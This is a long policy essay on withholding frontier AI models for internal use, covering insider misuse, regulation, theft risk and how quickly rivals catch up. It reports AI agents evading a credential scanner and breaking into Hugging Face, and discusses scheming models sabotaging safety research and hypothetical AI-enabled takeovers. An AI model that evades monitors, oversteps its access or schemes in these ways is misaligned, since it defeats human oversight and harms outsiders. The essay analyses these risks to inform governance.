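OpenAI draws a more hopeful lesson from its long-running model, which is that a small group of employees using a model under close monitoring can help the company find faults and fix them before millions of people have access. Some faults appear only in use because tests never quite match real work. An OpenAI employee known as roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken a popular system away from its own staff even though this slowed their work.

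Zvi, who quotes that remark, praises OpenAI for the pause and for its candour, but thinks the repair left the main problem in place, because the monitor catches a model that tries to get round its limits without removing the tendency to try. He expects that as models improve, they will find methods the monitor's designers didn't foresee. He suggests the right response may sometimes be to abandon the training run and start again, though he admits this currently looks unreasonably demanding.

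OpenAI added a monitor and also trained the model to remember its instructions. Zvi doubts that forgetting was the real problem, and the disguised credential supports his view. The model had just encountered the scanner and stated that it was evading it, so it can't have forgotten the restriction.

Limited use protects outsiders only if somebody is watching the model and it can't reach them. The July tests met neither condition, and the agents had been inside Hugging Face for days before OpenAI found out. Monitoring has improved since then. In the September chatbot incident, according to Mint, it alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, which is still a long time for an agent that has reached the internet.

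OpenAI has also moved some of its precautions earlier, as METR had asked developers to do. While preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Apollo will examine some unreleased models, while METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

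Limited internal use is easiest to defend as a step towards release, because the developer then has a commercial reason to fix the problems it finds. A developer has less reason to fix problems in a model it never intends to sell, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

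## Does secrecy weaken the checks on the model and its owners?

When a model is public, customers complain about it, outside researchers probe it for faults and journalists write about it. Keeping the model internal removes most of this scrutiny, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's staff to notice when it goes wrong and to use it decently. The second premise of the plan to keep people safe by withholding a model is that its operators are trustworthy. Secrecy makes this premise harder to check, and may also make it less true, because people who know that nobody is watching can more easily cut corners or serve themselves.

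### What insiders can do with an internal model

Stix and colleagues expect internal use to differ from public use in three ways. The safeguards may be weaker, some people in the company may have privileged access, and the company may use the model in ways it would never allow a customer to.

Privileged access can include the ability to write the model's standing instructions. An employee who could do this without restriction could instruct the model always to act in that employee's interest. Stix and colleagues mention a related case from early 2025 involving Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to press reports, which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, the model was at one point instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok 3 was a public product, whereas a similar instruction in an internal model might never become known outside the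 company.

A company can give access to an unreleased model to all its staff, to chosen teams or to a few leaders. A smaller group contains fewer people who might misuse the model, but also fewer who might notice misuse and object. The need for people who can notice misuse conflicts with the usual security advice to give as few people as possible access to the weights. A company can ease this conflict by restricting who may copy the weights while letting many more people see how colleagues use the model.

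AI research is the most important use that involves giving a model special permissions. A model that writes the code for training its successors may need permission to start training runs and change the company's software. Unless the company deliberately limits its access, the model might also be able to alter the systems that monitor it. Stix and colleagues worry about what they call scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A scheming model with these permissions could sabotage safety research or pass its aims on to the next model. The researchers present this as a possibility, and wrote in 2025 that there was no public evidence about what permissions companies give their internal models.

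Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that such a model is hard to inspect even for people with access to it. It may call on other models and change code that they depend on. Filtering its requests, reviewing its outputs or auditing it periodically would each cover only part of the risk.

### How a few people could gain power

People who want to abuse a powerful organisation usually need help from many others, any of whom may refuse, resign or talk. Stix and colleagues point out that ordinary corporate abuse requires human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, and that a traditional coup needs many conspirators. An intent-aligned model could do much of these helpers' work without objecting. The obedience that makes premise 1 true therefore removes one of the usual protections against untrustworthy operators.

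In one hypothetical example, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's newest model. They may have bad intentions from the start, or begin with harmless uses and gradually start serving their own ends. The model helps them write persuasive material, exploit people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. If the armed forces also depend on the company's AI systems, the group could make those systems secretly loyal to it, or use the model to hack into automated weapons.

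Outsiders might get little warning, because the company could improve its models through better methods without visibly buying more chips. Stix and colleagues illustrate the possible speed with a calculation. They assume that better methods currently make training three times as efficient each year, and that using an internal model for research raises this to nine times. If *t* is the time in years needed to make what used to be a year's progress, then:

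9ᵗ = 3, so *t* = ½.

The company would make a year's progress in six months. The ninefold figure is an assumption, and progress might be slower if researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

The coup is also hypothetical, and it requires AI that exceeds the best human experts at persuasion, military command and hacking. The group would need a large lead too, because other companies and governments would have AI of their own. Smaller abuses would not require a model far beyond today's. A company could use an internal model to search for critics among its employees, or to find personal information about a politician who wants to regulate it. Either would be hard for anyone outside the company to detect.

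### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret increases both the risk of losing control of it and the risk that a few people will use it to control everyone else.

He expects the leaders of an AGI project to hide it for at least a few months, because they fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the model was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. This group would have to judge, for example, whether a well-behaved model was only pretending, and whether to pay for a redesign that would make the model less capable but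 its reasoning easier to monitor.

Kokotajlo thinks such a group would probably end up with a misaligned model that it believed to be aligned. In his view, developers can find and repair many of the faults that a model doesn't try to hide. But once a model is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions, a single hidden fault could be catastrophic. Hurried development would probably produce a few such faults, and a small team has less chance of catching them.

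If the model did turn out to be aligned, the same few people would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo suggests that, even if they aren't wicked, they might fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask the model how to avoid it.

He also expects them to tell the White House, because this would weaken the threat from whistleblowers. If an employee exposed a project that the president knew nothing about, the president might shut it down. A president who was already involved would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor.

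Kokotajlo used to think openness would be harmful because it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway.

The argument is largely a forecast, and the Axios report suggests that people inside AI companies have been willing to talk so far. But Axios's sources spoke anonymously, so the report only partly addresses Kokotajlo's worry.

He guessed in 2025 that companies announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. In the calculation by Stix and colleagues, training methods become about 2.3 times as efficient in nine months at the ordinary pace, and about 5.2 times as efficient at the faster pace. The same delay would therefore hide much more from the public if AI were speeding up the research.

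One critic replied under the essay that power will belong to whoever chooses the AI's goals, whether or not the public knows about it. The critic argued that a president who is told about the project can take control of it, and that developers who try to involve everyone have no reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. This is a good reason to doubt that publicity alone would distribute power. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions under his proposals, though it would hear from many more people first. But publicity would also give courts, legislatures and voters a chance to intervene, which they don't have if they don't know the project exists.

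### Would more examiners make the model safer?

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking these models. Computer security engineers hold a similar belief about software: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Hall and colleagues describe how the field came to act on this belief. In 1991 the security company RSA offered prizes to people who could find weaknesses in its systems, and many companies now pay outsiders to report faults. The American standards agency NIST chooses new encryption methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish its full design. Companies use the winning methods even in products whose design is otherwise secret.

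Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says openness improves security only if people study the code and the developers promptly fix any flaws found. An internal model fails the first condition because outsiders have no access to it. Many AI companies also discourage people from studying their public models. Their terms of service forbid some of the necessary tests, and some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings.

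The second condition is a problem for all AI models. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can point to the weights that make a model deceive people. Developers have to retrain the model and hope the fault disappears without another replacing it. Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sam Marks, who for this reason asks whether biosecurity might be a better comparison than computer security.

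That limits what outside examiners can achieve, but a developer that can't repair a fault can still disconnect the model from the internet, avoid using it to train other models, or stop using it altogether. Examiners may be especially useful for this decision because they have no product to finish and no research that depends on the model.

Publishing a fault is also less dangerous when the model is internal. If somebody publishes a way to make a public model help with weapons, anyone can try it until the developer fixes it. Outsiders can't send requests to an internal model. They could still exploit some faults, for example by planting hidden instructions on a web page that the model reads, and anyone who stole the weights could exploit all of them. To limit these risks, examiners could tell the company the details and publish only the general finding.

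The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence for relying on outsiders. Hugging Face noticed and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, but neither of the two victims that Anthropic had contacted by late July had noticed anything. These outsiders could only have seen the damage, while an examiner with access to the model might have found its tendency to cause such damage before any occurred.

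### Disclosure without release

A developer can tell people about a model without giving it to them. Kokotajlo's preferred compromise is that the public should know what the newest models can do, and scientists should be able to study them and criticise the developer's safety arguments, while terrorists still can't get the weights. He proposes that companies:

- publish their internal models' scores on tests of ability, once these pass an agreed level
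- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use
- publish a "safety case", a document that argues why the company isn't endangering the public, and keep it up to date
- let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking for approval.

Stix and colleagues recommend sharing more detail with fewer people. Before using a model internally, a company would describe its abilities, test results and safeguards to selected staff and government agencies. One internal team would monitor the model's use, and a separate board would oversee the decisions. They suggest governments could offer help with security and energy supplies in return for the information.

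The main drawback of these proposals is that bad actors would also learn more. A thief, for example, would have a better idea of which model to steal. Kokotajlo accepts this drawback but thinks people exaggerate it, because a foreign government will probably know most of these facts from spying, and a safety argument doesn't help it train a model faster. That seems right for test scores and general safety arguments. But a detailed description of the company's monitoring could help somebody avoid it, so the company would have reason to show that description only to evaluators who agree to keep it confidential.

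His proposal for 10,000 researchers is riskier, because it turns internal deployment into a limited release. The researchers' access would make distillation possible, and any of them could lose a password. Outsiders used contractors' access to get into Claude Mythos Preview when far fewer than 10,000 people were supposed to have it. A few dozen evaluators would be easier to supervise, but they would miss more faults and depend more on the company's goodwill.

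Some writers would prefer to restrict models less. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an online essay, draws on the forecaster Eli Lifland's point that society gets less warning and less time to adapt if companies do their research with strong models while everyone else sees weaker ones. The essay concludes that when a model seems too dangerous for the public, people should also ask whether it is too dangerous for internal use. It admits that accepting some misuse to avoid centralising power would sound insane to many people.

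Whichever form disclosure takes, a safety case should state its limits. Hall and colleagues say that AI researchers usually describe what a system can guarantee and pay less attention to what it can't. They want developers to describe the dangers a claim excludes precisely enough that a reader who thinks of a new threat can tell whether the claim covers it. For an internal model, the safety case might state that it assumes the model has no internet access, or that it doesn't consider misuse by senior executives.

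### Laws that cover internal models

Some disclosure is now a legal duty. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York's RAISE Act followed in December. The European Union has its AI Act and a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will comply. Kwon and Casper compared what these rules required for internal models as of January 2026:

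| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Mentioned explicitly | Mentioned explicitly, for models with some connection to New York | Probably included, but untested |
| Regular reporting | Confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months | Much the same as California | A general safety framework, with detailed reports only for models that count as on the market |
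| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report at any stage of a model's life |

Both state laws put these duties on large developers of the most advanced models. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. SB 53 also requires the framework to explain how the developer secures unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

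California protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires an anonymous channel for their reports. New York's law has no equivalent protection, but it requires developers to register with the state and renew every two years. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

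The European position is less clear. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment at all. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying one "for own use in the Union". That could cover an internal model that a company's staff use in a European office, but less obviously one used only in California. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company couldn't use this exemption for a model that speeds up its commercial AI development, but no court seems to have ruled on this.

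Companies that sign the code agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also define "acceptable" themselves, within the limits of the Act.

These rules give the public very little information about internal models. California's summaries are confidential and exempt from its public records law, as Plural Policy notes. Companies may also remove trade secrets and security details from the frameworks they publish, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. From January 2027 a state office must report every year on critical safety incidents, but an analysis by the California Legislature says the reports will combine cases and leave out names.

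Regulators will get more information but may not be able to check it. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators receive summaries, not the underlying test data, and that neither state law provides for independent verification. Some duties apply when a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. If it assesses a model in January and then retrains it a little every day, the model may be very different by March even though no single change seemed important.

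Regulators also can't ask about a model they don't know exists. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. But its penalty is a ban on releasing the model, which wouldn't deter a company that doesn't plan to release it. Oversight of nuclear power is stricter, since American regulators keep inspectors at the plants.

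### Evaluators inside the companies

Voluntary pledges may lead to something closer to on-site inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised the same for his company, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators are a step in this direction.

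Evaluators inside a company could see its everyday use of a model, which regulators don't see under the state laws. They could compare the safety case with the records, ask staff about near misses and find out who has unusual access. But these pledges aren't legally binding, and a company that chooses its evaluators can also limit what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only one week of the Hugging Face affair, though its own staff had seen warning signs in May.

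Companies grant this access only under a confidentiality agreement, since none would let outsiders publish its training methods. If the agreement also covers the evaluators' conclusions, the evaluators can warn only the company, which may be the party they are worried about. The public would be better protected if evaluators could, without the company's consent, take a serious concern to a regulator and say publicly that they had done so.

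## How long can a capability stay in one developer's hands?

A developer that guards its weights perfectly can still lose its monopoly, because another developer may independently train an equally capable model. Even perfect secrecy would only slow this, by hiding the training methods and perhaps the fact that the capability is possible.

Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards. If a second company develops the same capability independently, it decides whether to withhold its own model, sell access or publish the weights. The first developer's caution then protects people only if the second company is equally cautious.

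### The risk of theft over several years

If *h* is the chance of theft in one year, the chance of at least one theft in *t* years is:

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ

Nobody outside the companies knows what *h* is, and the companies probably don't either. One informal definition of "state-proof" security, meant to be roughly RAND's SL5, is that a top-priority operation by a leading state would fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years. That works out as a yearly risk of about 5 to 11%:

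| Period | Chance of theft if the operation fails 90% of the time over two years | Chance of theft if it fails 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3% | 5% |
| One year | 5% | 11% |
| Five years | 23% | 43% |
| Ten years | 41% | 67% |

The calculation uses a constant yearly risk, although defences and attacks both improve. That risk is for one leading state that makes the theft a top priority every year. It would be lower if the state gave the theft less priority, and higher if a second determined state also tried.

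The most doubtful assumption is that the model stays worth stealing for ten years. No intelligence service would spend $1 billion to steal a model when it could download one as good, or train its own for less. The ten-year figures therefore matter only for a capability that nobody else reaches in that time. The risk over the first six months is small if the security is state-proof. Today's developers are well short of that standard, so a state that tried hard might be much more likely to succeed against them.

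Rediscovery also increases the risk of theft, because it gives thieves more targets. The chance that a single company has its weights stolen within two years is 10 to 20%. If three companies have equally dangerous models and equally good security, the chance that at least one has its weights stolen in that time is 27 to 49%, assuming the attempts on them are independent.

### The falling cost of training an equivalent

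Better training methods and better data steadily reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If the cost falls by a factor *f* each year, the time it takes to fall from C₁ to C₂ is:

*t* = log(C₁ ÷ C₂) ÷ log *f*

Suppose the first model with some capability costs $1 billion to train, which only the richest companies and states can afford. Many more organisations could pay $10 million, a hundredth as much. If the cost of training a model with that capability falls threefold a year, it will reach $10 million in 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). If it falls sixfold a year, that will take 2.6 years.

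*f* is hard to measure. An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the factor was about 4. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 from the fall in the price of using open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware.

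Cheaper hardware also lowers the cost of training a model to a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, while better methods cut the computing needed about threefold a year. Together, these reduce the cost by a factor of about 3.9 a year. With better methods alone, a model that needed 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

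Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing needed falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar ability from different years and finds that training computing fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. But the paper has little data for this method and calls it "quite unreliable".

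The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the least computing that any model so far has needed to reach a given score. The researcher averaged the results over many scores, weighting them by judgement, and found that the computing needed fell about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months.

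| Yearly fall in cost | Time from $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 3.9-fold (better methods and cheaper hardware) | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The lower rates are probably a better guide for a model that nobody outside the company has seen. MIRI's figure is about catching up with models whose scores were already public, so the followers knew the goal was reachable, and some may have trained on the leading models' answers.

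The formula may also overestimate how much small organisations benefit from algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could explain most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefit from both changes grows with the size of the training run, so a group with a small budget gains less than a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars.

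The final training run is only part of the expense. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), two Chinese companies that can copy much of what the leaders have done. Somebody with $10 million for the final run may therefore need several times that amount to work out how to do it.

None of these delays applies to the several companies that can spend $1 billion on a model today, because they don't have to wait for the price to fall. The formula is more useful for estimating when a capability will spread beyond them.

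### How far open-weight models lag behind

Any protection from withholding a model ends when someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Researchers have measured how long this takes by comparing each leading open-weight model with earlier closed models.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025. In 2026 the average lag was four months, or 8 points on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so a single pair is weak evidence.

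The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026. AISI first gave it 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February 2026, four months earlier.

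The second test was a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse on the network, though it was only about five months behind on the short tasks. The network had no defenders. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

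AISI therefore puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Its researchers didn't try hard to get the most out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Refusals hardly hindered them, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, they asked again.

Using its own index, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. Z.ai's tests had made it look much closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, only those two did better among the models Z.ai compared. A developer can choose which tests to publish, so Epoch AI's figure is probably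 more reliable.

Some evidence suggests that the lag is longer than public tests indicate. *How far behind are open models*, an online analysis, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same is true of Epoch AI's general index, the four-month lag it shows is really nearly eight months. But the private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that run open models for testers may run them badly. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

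An open-weight model that lags by half a year can still do harm. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

All of these measurements start from a closed model's release date, so any time the developer spent using the model internally before then has to be added. Kokotajlo guesses that this period lasts three to nine months. Adding that to AISI's lag of four to seven months gives 7 to 16 months from first internal use to an open-weight equivalent.

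A developer may stop being the only one with a capability long before everybody has it, since rivals also have unreleased models, and any of them may be just as capable.

### What happened to earlier leads

GPT-2 is the oldest well-known case. In 2019, two students replicated it and published their version while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version. This is weak evidence about today's models, because OpenAI had described GPT-2 publicly and training it was cheap by current standards.

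*Keeping up with the GPTs* gives two later examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to work through a problem at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, may have needed only a tenth of the computing that o1 did, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

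Epoch AI suggests a "four-minute mile" effect, in which other developers try harder to build a capability once somebody has shown it is possible. If so, a developer that hides a capability completely may remain the only one with it for longer than a developer that announces it but withholds the model. But complete secrecy prevents outside scrutiny.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, an article in an industry newsletter, describes the gap as widening and narrowing in cycles. One company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. An average lag of four months covers both the periods just after a jump and the periods when followers have nearly caught up. A developer usually considers withholding a model after a jump, when its lead is probably longer than average.

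Claude Mythos Preview came from such a jump, but restricting it made little difference to how soon another large company had something similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April 2026, the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023, though they are not necessarily equal. OpenAI evidently didn't need Anthropic's weights, and because training a large model takes weeks or months, it must have been well on the way before Anthropic's announcement.

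Open-weight developers took longer. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in June all came out before April. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in mid-October, came out in August. If Epoch AI measures its lag of six to seven months back from that date, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of January or February and still behind Mythos Preview. AISI warned in its own analysis that the earlier lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

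GLM-5.3 also shows how much depends on the second developer's choices. In August, Axios reported that Z.ai was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI listed the model as open-weight.

### Does withholding a model slow its rivals?

A follower can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leading model's answers, which is called distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares how much these help a company with about a tenth of the leader's computing power. The first two don't help it much more than they help the leader, which can run more experiments and copy its followers in return. Distillation helps the follower more, because the leader has already paid to train the model that produces the answers.

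Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs several-fold. About 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers are enough to transfer much of its ability to other models, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation works less well for very small models. On one set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

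A company that keeps its best model internal denies its rivals this help, and the formula for falling costs can be used to estimate roughly how much time that gains. Suppose distillation would have cut a follower's computing needs to a third. Without distillation, a follower on the same budget needs about one more year if training methods improve threefold a year, or about six more months if they improve tenfold. The gain may be smaller, because the follower can still distil the leader's older models or another company's new ones.

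So withholding a model slows independent rediscovery a little but can't stop it. It mostly delays poorer companies, because a rich rival such as OpenAI depends less on distillation.

A developer can also stay ahead indefinitely and still lose sole possession of each capability as others catch up. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up". A permanent lead may protect people from hacking, because defenders with the better model can find and repair flaws first. It does much less against somebody who wants to make a pathogen, because a model only has to be good enough to help them once, even if the leading company has since built a better one.

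### Nielsen: unrestricted models are easier to build

These measurements cover existing models. Nielsen, writing about far more capable AI, argues that unrestricted models will spread no matter what the first developer does.

Nielsen starts from the fact that useful and dangerous knowledge often come together. Quantum mechanics made much of modern medicine and electronics possible, and it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons. A model that understands biology well enough to design vaccines will probably understand it well enough to design viruses. Developers who want a model to understand the world also have a clear aim, because they can check its results against reality. An aligned model needs limits on top of that understanding, and people disagree about what the limits should be. Nielsen concludes that unrestricted systems are much easier to build than aligned ones, and that alignment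 is therefore "intrinsically an unstable situation, ripe for proliferation".

Nielsen thinks that even if one company builds an aligned system, armed forces, intelligence services and others will build their own, with different limits or none, unless a single organisation then comes to dominate the world completely. In a postscript from June 2025, he accepts that the first such systems will probably be extremely expensive, but he thinks that if an expensive one is possible, cheap ones will follow. The falling cost of today's models supports this, though nobody knows whether costs would fall in the same way for far more capable systems.

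Unrestricted systems are easier to build only in that their builders can leave out the refusals and the ethical aims. A system that ignores its user's wishes is of little use to a terrorist or an army, so anyone who wants to misuse a model still has to make it follow instructions, which is much of the work of alignment. An intent-aligned system is therefore easier to build than a value-aligned one. This makes Nielsen's argument more relevant to an obedient internal model, because its developer's work on obedience is the part that others would want to copy.

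How bad the spread would be depends on whether there is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill most people. He admits that nobody knows of one. He thinks one likely exists, while an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong. If there is none, unrestricted models might still do terrible damage, but societies could recover from it.

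Nielsen thinks the best reply is that people will defend themselves in other ways. Governments can control the equipment for making DNA, the police can watch dangerous groups, and defenders will have AI too. He expects this to work well at first but doubts that institutions can keep up for long. He uses fire to show that defense can cost far more than attack. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, but by one estimate the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. People have lived with fire for a very long time, which may offer some comfort, but they have managed this only because no single fire can destroy everything.

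The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if one system ends up in charge of the world, everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen agrees that alignment would matter then, but still considers it a secondary aim. He thinks companies will pay for it anyway because it makes their products more attractive, and that work on it brings the dangerous systems closer.

### Herd: somebody will give the wrong order

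*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an online essay by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, starts where Nielsen's argument ends, with several parties in possession of powerful AI. Herd assumes that alignment works, in the sense that each AI obeys its owner, and argues that disaster is still likely:

1. The first AI systems that match people across most kinds of thinking will probably follow orders, because that is easier to achieve than giving them good values and because their owners like power.
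2. The owners could use them for a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that prevents anyone else from building such a system. Unless AI improves very suddenly, this would mean sabotaging rival projects and then watching the whole world. It could fail or start a nuclear war, so the owners may not dare.
3. More people therefore get systems that can improve themselves.
4. Sooner or later one owner tells a system to hide, grow stronger and take over. Whoever does this first probably wins.

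Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and a single round. Everybody would be better off if nobody attacked, but each player does better by attacking, no matter what the others do. In a repeated game, players can punish an attacker, but that isn't possible if the first attack decides everything.

The more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one gives such an order. If each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year (an illustrative figure) and they decide independently, the yearly chance that at least one does is about 9% with nine owners and 63% with a hundred. Herd points out that the world has survived nuclear weapons so far with only nine states having them.

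Readers objected that the second and fourth steps conflict. If the first attack wins, it must have stopped everyone else, so it was a successful pivotal act and can't have been so hard. If no attack can stop others from building new systems, attacking first doesn't win. Herd accepted that the same abilities would serve for a first attack and a pivotal act, but replied that an act can be possible and still be bloody and dangerous. Herd argued that decent people will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the owner who acts first will tend to be the worst one.

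He also revised his conclusion two days after publishing the essay. He now thought the danger would be so obvious that the first groups with such AI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the AI spread, even at some risk. He thought people could survive with a handful of systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless somebody found a better way to cooperate. He hoped these governments would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, share the benefits widely, and use the time to work out how to give AI good values.

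Herd calls this a hope, and it would require a developer to do much more than withhold its model. The first owners would also have to stop everyone else from gaining the same capability, which would give a few people the kind of power that makes secret development dangerous.

His argument also depends on attack being easier than defence. He acknowledges this, observing that it is harder to stop explosions than to set them off by surprise. If defenders with better AI could reliably detect a hidden build-up of weapons or factories, the first to attack might lose. There is no evidence yet about whether attack or defence would be easier with systems this capable.

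### If the leader pulls away

Both arguments would be weaker if the leading developer's advantage grew so large that nobody could catch up. That could happen if AI systems take over much of AI research. The company with the best model and the most chips could then run more and better AI researchers than its rivals, and its lead in ability could widen even if its lead in computing stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years.

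An internal model would be especially valuable for extending a developer's lead, since rivals couldn't use it or learn from its answers. A leader whose research went twice as fast as its rivals' would gain a year on them every two years, as long as its methods didn't leak.

A developer with a wider lead wouldn't necessarily keep any one capability to itself for longer. Rivals can speed up their research with the AI they have, even if it is a year old, and AI is good at the kind of engineering that makes training cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could quickly lower the computing needed to reach a given level. Rivals might then be able to afford last year's dangerous capability sooner, even with the leader further ahead than ever.

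The leader could use its advantage to stop others from catching up, but this is Herd's pivotal act again. Governments could instead limit who may train powerful models by monitoring large clusters of chips and banning training runs above a certain size. Falling costs make this harder every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that regulators would have to keep lowering the permitted size, and that small, unmonitored clusters would eventually be enough to train such models. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computing would probably stop working.

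## What does withholding a model achieve if it is only temporary?

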